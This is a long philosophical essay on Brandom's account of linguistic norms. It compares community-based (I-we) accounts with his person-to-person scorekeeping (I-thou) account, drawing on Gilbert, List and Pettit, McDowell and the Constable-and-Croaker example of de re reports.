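I-we accounts often describe a community as accepting or rejecting a use of a word. In a few pages of *Making It Explicit*, Brandom asks what this could mean and raises four difficulties: what it is for a community to endorse something, how many members have to agree, who the experts are, and who counts as a member.

Individual people do the accepting, endorsing and correcting. A parent says "no, that's blue", or a shop assistant lets a remark pass. The English-speaking community doesn't speak as a body, so when a philosopher writes that the community endorses a use, this must be shorthand, presumably for a claim about what its members do.

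Talk of a community's verdict might be shorthand for a summary of its members' attitudes. Christian List, in *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, calls such a summary an aggregate attitude. For example, the statement that the current generation of teenagers likes Facebook is about most of the teenagers, who need not do anything together or even think of themselves as a group. List stresses that a group has an aggregate attitude only relative to some rule for combining its members' attitudes, such as taking the majority or the average. A pollster can choose the rule that suits her purpose. But if the correctness of a word also depended on the choice of rule, one observer could truly say that a use was correct and another that it was incorrect, even if they agreed about what all the speakers thought.

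### How many people, and which ones

Unanimity is too strict a requirement, even though it would avoid the need to choose a share. Among hundreds of millions of English speakers, someone will dissent from nearly any use of a word. But nothing determines what smaller share is enough. If three out of five people judge that a remark is an insult, it is one under a simple majority rule but not under a two-thirds rule. Even if the community has adopted a threshold, we would need to know what share of its members had to endorse it.

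Besides, people do not give every judgement the same weight. Most English speakers can't tell an elm from a beech, and they would take a botanist's word over that of everyone else in the street. So perhaps the community's verdict is the verdict of its experts. But an expert is someone whose judgement others *should* respect. Patients have often deferred to quacks, so a record of who defers to whom does not identify the experts. A record of who has usually been right would do better, but compiling it requires knowing which judgements were right, and the community's verdict was supposed to explain that. (Statisticians can estimate expertise from patterns of agreement, but only by making assumptions about how agreement is related to being right.)

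Membership raises the same problem because, like expertise, it seems to be a normative status. Someone seems to be a member because the community's norms apply to her, so that others may hold her to them. A theory that goes by the majority needs a way to decide who is a member, since toddlers, tourists with phrasebooks and parrots all produce English words, and at least the parrots have to be excluded. If one of the three people who called the remark an insult is a visitor still learning English, excluding her turns the majority into a tie. If members were defined as those whose use fits the community's pattern, anyone who misused "green" badly enough would stop being a member instead of being a member who was wrong. Defining them by where they live is no better, since some people in London do not speak English and many people in Lagos do.

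Brandom does not call these difficulties insuperable. They count against trying to build norms out of non-normative regularities in what people say and do by appealing to a communal verdict. Someone attempting that can't assume the notions of expert and member. An I-we theorist who does not aim at reduction may use both, as long as she admits that she is explaining some norms in terms of others. Brandom can hardly object to that, because his own account describes scorekeepers in normative terms from the start. Kripke's account also avoids much of the difficulty, since his teacher does not need the community to give a verdict on anything.

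### Joint commitment

The best reply to Brandom is that groups can have views of their own. Courts find people liable, companies make promises, and a couple may say "we believe that it's going to rain" without meaning that each of them believes it. Margaret Gilbert, whose demanding account of social rules holds that people owe one another compliance, has defended this reply since the 1980s. In *Modelling collective belief* (1987), Gilbert opposed "summative" accounts, which require most members of a group to believe whatever the group believes. She proposed that a group believes what its members jointly accept, and she later explained joint acceptance in terms of joint commitment.

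In *Joint Commitment*, Gilbert (2015) introduces the idea through personal decisions. Sophia decides to have lunch at Cafe Rosso and then absent-mindedly walks the other way. She has made a mistake because she had not changed her mind, even if she chose the café on a whim. Her decision committed her, though she could have cancelled it without telling anybody.

In a joint commitment, two or more people commit themselves as one. If Bob says "Shall we dance?" and Lily says "Yes! Let's", both have openly expressed their readiness to be committed together, and it is common knowledge between them that they have. That is enough to create the commitment. From then on neither can normally cancel it alone, and if Bob wanders off, Lily has the standing to rebuke him. (She may still have good reasons not to.)

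People can jointly commit to believing something "as a body", which requires them to talk and act, as far as they can, like a single person who believes it. In Gilbert's example, Betty and Joe are jointly committed to believing as a body that Joe is a brilliant mathematician. When Joe tells Betty that he is about to prove an important theorem, she must not react with amazement, though on Gilbert's view she need not personally believe that he is brilliant.

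What Betty and Joe share may not be a belief. *Joint Commitment and Collective Belief* (2015) traces this doubt to Gilbert's description of the commitment as one to *doing something* as a body, and explores a different description. The doubt matters for norms of word use because people who judge that a remark is an insult are usually trying to get something right, whereas Betty and Joe could keep their commitment even if Joe failed every exam he sat.

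Gilbert's *Social Rules as Plural Subject Phenomena* uses joint commitment to solve a problem about authority that she finds in the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's account of rules. For Hart, a group has a rule roughly when its members regularly do a certain thing, regard it as a standard for all of them, and think it justified to criticise anyone who deviates. Gilbert asks what entitles any one of them to lay down a requirement for the rest. Agreement among them doesn't seem to help, since they may all share a view without any of them having authority over the others. This sharpens Brandom's question about shares, because even if every member endorsed a use, we would still need to explain why the use was then binding on them.

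Gilbert answers that a population has a rule if and only if its members are jointly committed to accepting, as a body, a requirement to do a certain thing in certain circumstances. In her example, a mother, Becky, takes offence when her daughter Phoebe brings the cat in. Phoebe asks why Becky should care, and Becky replies that it is against *their* rule. Becky's reply is a good one because they owe it to each other to keep the rule.

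Joint commitment offers an answer to each of Brandom's four questions. The members endorse a rule by committing themselves together. All of them have to take part, though they may personally disagree with what they jointly accept. They can commit themselves to accepting whatever Jones tells them. This gives Jones authority, but it does not ensure that Jones can tell an elm from a beech. The members are the parties to the commitment, who may be strangers. In Gilbert's example, people are party to a commitment as inhabitants of an island, and anyone who moves away is no longer bound by it.

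The answer about numbers leaves a problem, because everyone still has to be ready to join the commitment. Gilbert thinks people can become ready gradually. Someone speaks of "our rule", nobody objects, and the phrase spreads until it is clear to everyone that everyone is ready to be committed. But if two people out of five openly refuse to count a remark as an insult, the five have no joint commitment to count it as one. They could have committed themselves beforehand to following the majority, but most people who argue about insults have not.

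Joint commitment also seems to presuppose too much to explain how there are norms at all. Michael Rosen (1989), in a review of Gilbert's *On Social Facts*, objects that people who make a joint commitment must already be able to recognise what others do as a sign of commitment, and to see that a commitment has more than prudential force. Given these abilities, it is no more surprising that they form groups than that they have chess pieces and traffic signals. The hard part is to explain how they acquired the abilities. Neil Williams similarly argues that Gilbert's account of how groups form is circular because it presupposes an existing collectivity.

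Gilbert can reply that she never set out to explain meaning this way. According to Rosen, she defends an individualist view of language, on which using a word in a certain sense is "solely a matter of how it is with me now". On this view, someone who had always been alone in the world could do it. An I-we theorist who borrows joint commitment to explain the norm for "green" is therefore using it to explain something that Gilbert thinks requires no community.

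### Three judges and a contract

List and the philosopher Philip Pettit approach group views through the procedures by which groups form them. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, start from a puzzle that legal scholars had noticed in courts with several judges. Suppose that a defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract (p) and he did something that breached it (q). Three judges vote as follows:

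| | p: valid contract | q: breach | p and q: liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts p, accepts q and rejects "p and q". This happens because different pairs of judges accept p and q, and only Judge 1 belongs to both pairs. The court therefore faces what List and Pettit call a discursive dilemma, in which it cannot both follow the majority on every question and keep its judgements consistent.

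A majority of a group can even accept each premise of an argument whose conclusion every member rejects. List and Pettit imagine three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should make the sacrifice only if the danger is serious, the guard would be effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these conditions, so all three vote against the sacrifice. Yet each condition has a two-to-one majority in its favour.

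The same thing can happen with word use. Let p be the claim that a remark was about Anna, and q the claim that it demeaned whoever it was about. If three speakers divide as the judges did, most accept p and most accept q, but most deny that the remark was about Anna and demeaned her. A theory on which a statement is correct whenever most speakers accept it implies that both claims and the denial are correct, although they cannot all be true.

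Choosing a different share does not remove the problem. List and Pettit prove that no rule for combining judgements can meet three conditions and also guarantee that the group takes a view on every question, never contradicts itself and accepts whatever follows from what it accepts. The first condition is that the rule works for every combination of judgements that rational members could hold. The second is that it treats members alike, so that swapping two members' opinions would not change the result. The third is that it treats questions alike, so that the group's judgement on each question depends only on the members' judgements on that question, and in the same way for every question.

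Of the three judges, two accept p, two accept q, and two accept the denial of "p and q". If the rule treats all judges alike and all questions alike, whether the court accepts a statement depends only on how many judges accept it. The court must therefore accept all three statements or none of them. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, it must accept "p and q", because it must take a view on every question, but then it fails to accept p, which follows from "p and q". The argument applies to simple majorities, two-thirds majorities, and even a rule on which minorities win.

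A group that wants a coherent view therefore has to give something up. The court could vote on p and q and derive the answer about liability, but it would then find against the defendant even though two of its three judges think he is not liable. It could instead vote only on liability and find for him, or let one judge decide. The logic of the case does not settle which procedure to use. Members may even disagree about which questions are the premises, since someone who is sure that the defendant is not liable may reasonably doubt, on that basis, that there was a contract.

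Sometimes the members' opinions happen to fit together well enough for majority voting to work. Suppose an odd number of people can line up so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. The person in the middle then always agrees with the majority, so the majority's opinions are as consistent as hers. Discussion might bring people closer to such an arrangement, but it might also drive them apart.

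A group willing to leave some questions open has a principled way to decide how large a majority to require. With k questions, it can avoid contradiction by accepting only statements that more than (k − 1)/k of its members accept. Fewer than 1/k of the members then dissent from any one accepted statement. Since the group accepts at most k statements, the members who dissent from at least one of them make up less than the whole group. At least one member therefore accepts every statement on the list, and if she is consistent, the list is too.

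For the court's three questions, the share has to be more than two thirds, so all three judges must agree. For a hundred questions, it has to be more than 99 per cent. A language raises far more than a hundred connected questions, so the principled threshold is very close to universal agreement, which was too strong a requirement.

### Which groups have views of their own

Some groups have good reason to accept these drawbacks. List and Pettit describe a political party that announces in January, after a majority vote, that it will cut taxes, and in June that it will spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. If it votes without regard to its earlier decisions, it may end up with a programme it can't carry out. *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency* identifies Pettit's key claim as the idea that some groups face overwhelming pressure to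 put coherence first, even if they come to hold views that many or all of their members reject.

In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit argue that such groups can be agents over and above the people who compose them. The members' attitudes still determine the group's, but, as the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains, they do so holistically, with the members' whole sets of attitudes fixing the group's whole set. For example, if Judge 3 had thought that there was neither a contract nor a breach, the votes on liability would still have been one to two, but the majority would have rejected q, and a court that votes on the premises would have found for the defendant.

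For courts and committees, this is a good answer to Brandom's doubt about communal endorsement. A court's finding is more than a loose description of what most of its judges think, because most of them may think the opposite. The other three difficulties hardly arise for a court either, since the law determines who sits on it, how many votes decide a case and which experts it may hear. But these arrangements are themselves norms, so while they help to explain why a particular defendant is liable, they don't explain how there came to be norms in the first place.

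Most users of a language have no such arrangements. English speakers have never agreed which questions to vote on first, or what to do when their majorities conflict. This is harmless for many uses of "green", because nearly everyone agrees and any sensible rule would give the same result. But the choice of rule matters for disputed uses, and the speakers have no agreed rule, which makes them more like the teenagers who like Facebook than like a court.

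An official language academy does not solve the problem. In 2020 the Académie française ruled that "Covid" is feminine in French, and many French speakers went on treating it as masculine. An I-we theorist who sides with the academy has to explain why speakers should defer to it, which raises the difficulty about experts. If she sides with the speakers, she has to say how many of them must agree for their usage to count as the community's verdict.

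Even a court relies on norms of word use that no court established. Judges can disagree about whether a defendant breached a contract only if they understand "breach" in much the same way. They may have learned that word from a textbook, but they learned the textbook's simpler words from particular people, who corrected them without first consulting the community.

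## Brandom's alternative: each person keeps score on the others

Brandom builds his account from encounters like these, in which one person keeps score on what another is committed and entitled to. The image comes from David Lewis, who in 1979 compared conversation to a baseball game, where the score affects what players may do next and each play changes the score.

In Brandom's game, each player keeps a score for every player, including herself. Unlike in baseball, there are no umpires and no official score to check hers against.

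### What an assertion changes

Suppose Ruth holds up a British penny and says "this penny is copper" while Sam listens. Sam attributes a commitment to her. From then on he treats her as having claimed that the penny is copper, and he will object if she later says otherwise without withdrawing the claim.

Sam then adds what follows from the claim. If the penny is copper, it is metal, it conducts electricity, and an ordinary magnet won't pick it up. Ruth is committed to all of this, even if she has never thought about magnets. Her claim also conflicts with others. In one of Brandom's examples, someone who says a coin is copper cannot be entitled to say that it is less dense than water. On his view, the word "copper" gets its meaning from connections like these. A parrot that squawks "copper" whenever it sees a penny may be good at picking out pennies, but it hasn't claimed anything, because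 nothing follows for the parrot from what it squawks.

Wanderer distinguishes the kinds of connection a scorekeeper has to track. Some inferences pass on commitment, as when Ruth's claim commits her to the penny being metal, while others pass on only entitlement. The penny's reddish colour may entitle Ruth to conclude that it is copper, but she could accept that it is reddish and wait to see the date before deciding. Two claims are incompatible if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. People can still be committed to both, because people do contradict themselves. If Ruth adds that a magnet would pick the penny up, Sam should count her as committed to both claims and entitled to neither until she gives one up.

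Sam can treat Ruth as entitled to her claim without first demanding a proof. Entitlement is the default, and he withholds it only if he has a reason to, such as an incompatible claim she has already made. Without this default there would be a regress much like the one about rules. If nobody were entitled to a claim until she had given a reason for it, and every reason were a further claim, nobody could become entitled to any claim.

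An assertion also changes other people's scores. Once Ruth has spoken, Tom may repeat that the penny is copper, and if someone asks how he knows, he can say that Ruth told him. She then has to answer the question. So a speaker who makes an assertion claims authority, by licensing others to rely on her, and takes on a responsibility to defend what she said.

Now suppose Sam sees that the penny is dated 2005 and tells Ruth that pennies from that year are steel with a copper coating. (The Royal Mint switched to copper-plated steel in 1992.) Sam's challenge is also an assertion, so Ruth can ask him how he knows. She can defend her own claim by offering another from which it follows, or by deferring to someone else who made it. She can also withdraw it. If she does none of these, Sam stops treating her as entitled to the claim but still treats her as committed to it. Tom loses his entitlement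 as well, unless he has some other reason to think the penny is copper.

A speaker may also be entitled to a claim because she judges such things reliably, even if she can't explain how, just as most people can't explain how they recognise green. But suppose a shop assistant knows that the lamp above the counter makes blue things look green. If a customer under the lamp says "this scarf is green", the assistant has reason to withhold entitlement, even though the customer hasn't been careless and doesn't know anything is wrong.

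### Why each speaker needs two records

What follows from a claim depends on what else one takes to be true. Suppose Ruth says that a penny is copper. She thinks it is the one her grandfather gave her, while Sam thinks it is the one Tom dropped. Her claim then implies, given her belief, that the penny from her grandfather is copper and, given Sam's, that the penny Tom dropped is copper.

Sam therefore needs two records on Ruth, or in Brandom's phrase two sets of books. When Ruth claims that p, Sam works out the first record from p and her other beliefs. It contains what she acknowledges, or would acknowledge if she thought it through. He works out the second from p and what he himself takes to be true, and it contains what he takes her to be really committed to. For instance, a friend with a timetable would enter the early train to Edinburgh only in the second record on the traveller.

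Sam can fill in the first record from what Ruth does as well as what she says. In Wanderer's example, a pilot says "I shall pull back on the yoke" (the control column) and then does so. The pilot could acknowledge the same commitment by simply pulling back. If Ruth calls the penny copper and then reaches for a magnet to get it out of a drain, Sam may conclude that she hasn't accepted everything her claim commits her to.

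The second record contains Sam's opinions about the facts, and these may be wrong, but he can't improve the record by leaving them out. If someone asked him to list everything he believes about the penny and then, separately, everything that is true of it, he could only write the same list twice. He can admit that some item on the list is probably false, but he can't say which one and still believe it.

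Brandom treats knowledge in the same way. *Brandom and the Pragmatist Quest for Semantic Objectivity* singles out his claim that assertions are primarily claims to knowledge. Philosophers have traditionally held that a person knows something if she believes it, is justified in believing it, and it is true. For Brandom, when Sam says that Ruth knows something, he attributes to her a commitment, which corresponds to belief, and an entitlement, which corresponds to justification. He also calls her belief true, which means taking on the same commitment himself. So Sam might say that Ruth was entitled to think the penny was copper but didn't know it, because he thinks it is steel.

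### The Constable and the Croaker

When people report what somebody believes, they often leave it unclear which record they are drawing on. In one of Brandom's examples, a prosecutor says "the defence attorney claims a pathological liar is a trustworthy witness". The attorney had said only that the man who just testified was trustworthy, and "pathological liar" is the prosecutor's description. The prosecutor could more clearly say that the attorney claims *of* a pathological liar that he is a trustworthy witness. This is a *de re* report, which describes what a belief is about in terms the reporter accepts, whereas a *de dicto* report gives the belief in terms the believer would accept.

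Brandom works through a longer example on page 595 of *Making It Explicit*. There are rumours that a desperate fugitive, a stranger, is passing through a village. The Constable tells the Inspector that the fugitive is the man he saw the evening before, scurrying through a dark courtyard. But according to the Inspector, that man was the Croaker, a harmless villager. The Constable knows the Croaker well and would never suspect him of being the stranger. The Inspector can report the Constable's claim in two ways:

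| | *De dicto* | *De re* |
|---|---|---|
| The report | "The Constable claims that the man he saw in the courtyard is the fugitive." | "The Constable claims of the Croaker that he is the fugitive." |
| Who accepts the description of the man | the Constable | the Inspector |
| What the report gives | what the Constable takes himself to be committed to | what the Inspector takes him to be really committed to |

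To see how the Inspector gets from one report to the other, let f be the fugitive, m the man in the courtyard and c the Croaker. The Constable claims that f = m, and the Inspector believes that m = c. Together these imply that f = c, so in the Inspector's view the Constable is committed to the claim that the Croaker is the fugitive. The Constable, however, is sure that f ≠ c, so from the same claim he concludes that the man in the courtyard was not the Croaker (m ≠ c).

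The Inspector can't add *everything* he believes to the Constable's claim, because he too is sure that f ≠ c, and the result would be a contradiction. Instead he uses m = c to work out whom the claim is about, and f ≠ c to judge that it is false. So compiling the second record takes judgement, because the scorekeeper has to decide which of his own beliefs to use in interpreting a claim and which to use in assessing it.

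The two reports are useful for different things. If the Inspector wants to predict what the Constable will do, he needs the *de dicto* report. The Constable will probably ask at the inn about strangers, and if he passes the Croaker on the way he will wish him good evening. The *de re* report would make this behaviour baffling. But if the Inspector wants to check the Constable's claim, the *de re* report is the useful one, because he thinks the claim is true only if the Croaker is the fugitive.

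*De re* reports also help people learn from others whose beliefs differ from theirs. Suppose a child comes home and says, "The sticker lady says no swimming until Friday." The child doesn't know that the woman who gives out stickers is a nurse, but her father does. He concludes that the nurse has said no swimming until Friday, and he cancels a lesson.

This ability matters a great deal to Brandom. If a word's meaning depends on the inferences people draw with it, and people with different beliefs draw different inferences, it is hard to see how they ever mean the same thing. Whiting, in *Meaning holism and De Re Ascription*, explains that Brandom responds by appealing to *de re* reports and refuses to single out some of a concept's inferences as the ones that make up its meaning. Whiting thinks this problem about communication is real.

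For Brandom, communication requires people to be able to move between one another's perspectives, but not to share beliefs. This seems right about the sticker lady, but the father replaces only the child's description of the nurse. He keeps "no swimming until Friday", and he has to understand those words much as she does. The Inspector likewise keeps the Constable's words "is the fugitive". A *de re* report can work when people differ over who someone is, but only if they understand the rest of the sentence in much the same way.

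### The same dispute from the Constable's side

The Constable in turn keeps score on the Inspector, and he treats the Inspector's report as the Inspector's opinion. He hears the Inspector claim that the man in the courtyard was the Croaker (m = c). The Constable himself takes the fugitive to be the man in the courtyard (f = m). He can therefore report that the Inspector claims *of* the fugitive, a dangerous stranger, that he is the Croaker.

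Each man thus finds the other committed to f = c, although neither believes it. Each thinks the other has mistaken one man for another. Since both are sure that the Croaker is not the fugitive, they can agree that at least one of them must be wrong. Both may be wrong, because the man in the courtyard could have been the baker.

Brandom's story leaves open who was in the courtyard and includes only what is so "according to the Inspector". A reader who assumes the Inspector is right has started to keep score on the two men herself, and either of them could treat her view as one more opinion.

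This symmetry is the core of the I-thou account. The Inspector distinguishes between what the Constable takes himself to be committed to and what he is really committed to, and the Constable draws the same distinction about the Inspector. Nobody has to consult the village, and if they did, its judgement would be one more opinion to assess. (Jürgen Habermas has objected that Brandom's scorekeepers observe one another instead of talking to one another.)

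Brandom credits the American philosopher Donald Davidson with the idea that the concept of objective truth arises from interpretation. On Davidson's account, an interpreter has to work out both what a speaker's words mean and what he believes, since the same remark can be evidence of either. In an example Davidson gave in 1974, a ketch sails past and your companion says "look at that handsome yawl". Ketches and yawls both have two masts but differ in where the smaller one stands. Your companion may have misjudged the position of the mast, or he may use "yawl" for what you call a ketch. If he has good eyesight and a clear view, the second explanation becomes more plausible.

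To decide between them, you have to rely on your own view of the boat. You also have to interpret most of what he says as reasonable by your own standards, because if you took him to be wrong about masts, sails and water, you would have little reason to think he was talking about boats at all. You can count a particular remark as a mistake only against this background of agreement. In 1975 Davidson argued that a person can have beliefs only if she understands that they may be mistaken, and that the contrast between truth and error emerges only when people interpret one another.

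Davidson's interpreter and Brandom's scorekeeper both measure another person's claims against their own beliefs. The interpreter mainly works out which sentences a speaker holds true, while the scorekeeper also tracks what the speaker has a right to say and what she must defend.

### Global and local privilege

On pages 599 to 601 of *Making It Explicit*, Brandom distinguishes the two kinds of account in terms of privilege. A perspective has *global privilege* if its judgements define what is true and so cannot be wrong. Wright's 1980 account gives the community something close to this standing. Another philosopher might give it to the experts, or to future inquirers who have all the evidence.

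Brandom denies that any perspective is globally privileged. If one were, whatever seemed right to those who occupied it would be right, which is the problem Wittgenstein raised about a speaker who has no check on herself. The problem remains even if the privileged party is larger or better informed.

Each perspective does have *local privilege*: a person's own commitments have authority for her, but not in advance for anyone else. The Inspector has to use his own beliefs to work out what the Constable is really committed to, so he can't treat them as just one set of opinions among many. But he can still be wrong. If he learns tomorrow that the Croaker spent the whole evening in hospital, he will count his earlier claim that the man was the Croaker as a mistake. He will then be keeping score on his earlier self, much as the Constable did.

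Brandom does not make entirely clear what makes a commitment someone's *own*. Wanderer points out that he seems to give two answers. Early in the book, he treats acknowledging a commitment as, in effect, attributing it to oneself. Much later, he writes that undertaking commitments cannot be reduced to attributing them, "even to oneself". Wanderer treats the later remark as an outlier, because Brandom explains nearly everything else in the book from the standpoint of someone who attributes commitments.

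The later remark seems closer to what local privilege requires. Suppose a therapist persuades a man that he has long believed his brother to be a cheat, but the man still can't find any reason to think his brother cheats. He now attributes the belief to himself, but he may refuse to reason from it, and may say no if someone asks whether his brother cheats. The commitments with local privilege are the ones a person is prepared to reason and act from, and he can attribute a belief to himself without being prepared to do either.

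According to Brandom, all perspectives share "the structure, not the content" of the distinction between what is correct and what someone merely takes to be correct. Everyone makes the distinction, but people put different claims on each side of it. The Inspector counts "the man was the Croaker" as correct, while the Constable counts it as something the Inspector merely takes to be correct.

Two people who face each other likewise both distinguish left from right, but the door on one person's left is on the other's right. The comparison is misleading in one way, because these two people agree about where the door is, while the Constable and the Inspector disagree about who was in the courtyard. The Inspector doesn't mean that the man was the Croaker *for him*, and neither would be content to hear that each was right from his own point of view. Brandom's account is therefore not relativism,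 at least as the participants see things.

The account may still seem to describe only a clash of opinions, in which each person calls his own opinion the truth. To secure objectivity in *Making It Explicit*, Brandom relies on the structure of scorekeeping, along with formal proofs that a claim's being true is different from everyone's accepting it. *Brandom and the Pragmatist Quest for Semantic Objectivity* argues that objectivity is best secured by the conceptual realism of his later work, on which the world has a conceptual structure whether or not anybody thinks about it.

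A well-known thought experiment also supports giving the community a larger role. In 1979 the philosopher Tyler Burge imagined a patient who tells his doctor that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. He is wrong, because arthritis affects only the joints. Burge then imagined the same man, with the same physical history, in a community where people also use "arthritis" for certain ailments of the thigh. There he would say the same words without making that mistake. Burge concluded that what the man believes depends partly on how his community uses the word.

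An I-thou theorist might reply that the first doctor is keeping score in her own terms and reporting *of* arthritis that her patient thinks it is in his thigh. Loeffler (2013), in *Belief ascriptions and social externalism*, finds that Brandom's theory of belief reports, taken by itself, offers a new response to Burge, but argues that Brandom can't use this response once he combines the theory with his accounts of meaning and scorekeeping. If Loeffler is right, Brandom can't escape Burge's argument this way, and the community may help to fix *which* claim the patient has made. This is still far short of global privilege, because even if the community's use of "arthritis" fixes what the word applies to, it doesn't follow that everyone in the community is right about who has arthritis.

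### How people settle disputes

If no perspective is globally privileged, people have to settle their disputes case by case, by asking who has the better reason. Brandom calls this a "messy retail business". The Constable might point out that the man in the courtyard ran, and that the Croaker has a bad knee. The Inspector might answer that he found the Croaker's cap by the gate. Each then has to decide how much weight to give the other's evidence, and whether to change his own score.

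They could ask the landlady, who was at her window. If her answer ends the dispute, it does so because each man treats her as a reliable witness, and either could later find out that she had been asleep. They may also disagree about what makes a witness reliable, or whether a cap is better evidence than a knee. Brandom holds that principles for weighing evidence are as open to challenge as claims about who was in the courtyard, so adopting a principle does not give anyone a neutral standpoint. The Inspector outranks the Constable and can order him to stop searching the inn, but the order is not evidence that the man was the Croaker.

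An I-we theorist may object that this account describes disputes without saying what would make either side right. The objection seems unfair in the fugitive's case. A theory of norms should explain what it is for the Constable to be wrong, but it doesn't have to establish whether he is, which is a matter for the police to investigate.

The complaint has more force for greetings, where the standard seems to come from those involved. If a newcomer insists on a ten-second bow among creatures that bow for five seconds, the best objection anyone could give is that the others bow for five. An I-thou theorist can accept this, since someone who assesses a greeting may treat local custom as decisive. The theorist can still deny that custom is decisive for every norm.

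The five people who disagree about whether a remark is an insult are probably somewhere in between. Each keeps two records on each of the other four, forty in all, whereas an I-we account compares five people with one group. Suppose the remark used a nickname, and one of the two who saw no insult explains that the man it referred to chose the nickname himself. Two of the three who had called the remark an insult change their minds. The third replies that people sometimes choose a cruel nickname before others can give them a worse one. She is now outnumbered four to one, but she has given the others a reason they had not considered, and they have to decide whether it is a good one.

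## Can everyone be wrong?

Someone who is outnumbered four to one may still be right, and if she gives a good reason, the others may come to see it. It is harder to understand how people could be wrong when nobody dissents. From the 1920s until 1956, nearly all biologists believed that human body cells contain 48 chromosomes. Then Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan used a better way of spreading chromosomes out under a microscope and counted 46. Biologists concluded that they had been wrong for over thirty years, not that people had just lost two chromosomes.

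A communal error occurs when all members of a community agree on something and are wrong. The possibility of such errors is the main test for choosing between I-we and I-thou accounts. If a mistake is a departure from the community's judgement, it is hard to see how the whole community could make one.

### McDowell's objection

John McDowell pressed this problem in *Wittgenstein on Following a Rule* (1984). He was mainly criticizing Wright's 1980 reading of Wittgenstein, according to which no pattern of correct use exists until people ratify it. Marie McGinn explains McDowell's two objections to the view that a community's responses determine what is correct in a new case: it revises common sense, and it destroys the idea of someone's meaning something by a word.

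Although Wright's view seems to be only about words, it also revises common sense about the things they describe. Suppose somebody dyed a scarf in the dark and it has lain at the bottom of a drawer ever since. Most people would say that the scarf is already either green or not green. Whether it is green depends on what the dye did to the wool and on what something has to be like to count as green. Wright's view doesn't change what the dye did. But if nothing settles whether wool in that condition counts as green until people look at it and agree, then nothing yet settles whether the scarf is green.

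An I-we theorist might accept this, since common sense has been wrong before. Some philosophers have concluded that only agreement can provide a standard, and that we should therefore give up the idea that a judgement can be correct regardless of what people are inclined to say.

McDowell intends his other charge to rule out this response. He argues that if whatever everyone approves of is correct, the community has no check on itself, like Wittgenstein's lone speaker. Its talk of correctness would then rest on nothing more than people making similar noises in similar circumstances. One of them could be out of step with the others without being wrong, just as someone who yawns at half past twelve makes no mistake when a hundred other people in the waiting room yawned at noon.

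McDowell makes the same complaint about Kripke's Wittgenstein. Kripke denies that agreement defines the right answer, but on his reading, what people may say still ultimately rests on what they are confidently inclined to say. In McDowell's view, Kripke and Wright both wrongly assume that either people must always interpret a rule before they can follow it, which starts the regress, or their most basic responses are blind reactions that no norm governs. He replies that someone brought up in a practice can respond without interpreting anything and still be following a rule. For example, when a parent tells a child to fetch the green cup, the child hears what the parent wants without having to interpret the words.

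This is a plausible description of how it feels to understand a word. It doesn't explain how creatures without norms could have acquired them, and McDowell doubts that philosophers need to explain that. His alternative relies on shared customs, so it isn't an I-thou account either. But the objection to Wright doesn't depend on that alternative.

### Experts, permanent agreement and ideal inquiry

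Brandom thinks McDowell's objection still applies if the I-we theorist picks a different group. He extends it to views that define truth by what experts accept, by what everyone will always accept, or by what people would accept at the end of an ideal inquiry, because each of these views gives some perspective global privilege.

Experts are the easiest case, because the people who believed humans had 48 chromosomes were the experts. The experts of 1957 were better because their methods were more likely to give the right number. A theorist who appeals to them for that reason is already relying on a right number that doesn't depend on the experts.

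If a claim were correct only when people agreed on it permanently, the figure of 48 would still be wrong, because it was accepted for only a few decades. But some errors may last for ever. Suppose a town burned down in 1311, the only surviving chronicle gives 1312 by mistake, and every other trace of the date has disappeared. Historians will always give the wrong year.

Charles Sanders Peirce suggested in 1878 that the truth is the opinion on which everyone who investigates is fated to agree. This is more promising, because it allows everyone now alive to be wrong. It also fits a distinction that Brandom draws in *Articulating Reasons* (2000). An assertion can be correct in the sense that the speaker was entitled to make it, for example by good evidence, or in the sense that things are as she says. A biologist who wrote in 1940 that humans have 48 chromosomes was entitled to say so, but the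 claim was false. Theories that explain meaning by when people may assert something have to derive the second kind of correctness from the first, and some do so by appealing to what people could assert in ideal conditions.

These conditions are hard to specify. If they are a definite list, such as unlimited time, honest colleagues and excellent microscopes, historians could meet every one and still give the wrong date for the fire. If they include having whatever evidence is needed to get the answer right, the inquirers can't go wrong, but only because the definition of ideal inquiry already relies on the idea of a right answer. Imagining that the inquirers were there to watch the fire doesn't always help, because their presence would make some claims false, such as the claim that nobody saw the fire start.

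Brandom's objection to defining truth as what ideal inquirers would accept is less damaging than his objection to defining it as what a community actually agrees on. Under the ideal-inquiry definition, actual communities can still be wrong about nearly everything. It rules out only the possibility of errors that no inquiry could uncover, and some people will accept that consequence.

### Proving that agreement is not truth

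An account can reject global privilege in words and still bring it back by accident. On pages 601 to 606 of *Making It Explicit*, Brandom tries to prove that his does not. If truth and universal agreement were the same thing, two principles would hold for every claim p. Writing E(p) for "everyone claims that p", they are:

p → E(p): if p, then everyone claims that p;

E(p) → p: if everyone claims that p, then p.

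On the first principle, the community is never ignorant of anything. On the second, it is never wrong.

To show that these principles fail, Brandom needs a definition of entailment that does not use truth. He bases it on incompatibility, in which commitment to one claim rules out entitlement to another. A claim p entails a claim q if everything incompatible with q is also incompatible with p, or Inc(q) ⊆ Inc(p), where Inc(p) is the set of claims incompatible with p.

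For instance, "this is a horse" entails "this is an animal", because whatever rules out its being an animal, such as its being a stone, also rules out its being a horse. The reverse entailment fails, because "this is a cow" rules out its being a horse but not its being an animal. One such claim is enough to show that an entailment fails, so for each principle Brandom has to find a claim that is incompatible with the "then" part but compatible with the "if" part.

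In a simple version of his example, a glacier scraped a rock long ago. Let g be "a glacier left these marks", and let E(g) be "everyone claims that g". Ruth has never thought about the marks. That is incompatible with E(g), but it doesn't count against g. So g does not entail E(g), and the community can be ignorant.

For the other principle, let n be "nobody has ever made a claim about the thing that left these marks", and suppose that everyone claims that n. Then everyone has made a claim about that thing, so what they all claim is false. In terms of the definition, "somebody has made a claim about it" is incompatible with n but not with E(n), because it follows from E(n). So E(n) does not entail n, and the community can be wrong.

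*De re* reports help answer the objection that people whose only knowledge of a thing is that it left some marks are not really making claims about it. Sam, who knows about the glacier, can report that these people claim *of* the glacier that nobody has ever made a claim about it.

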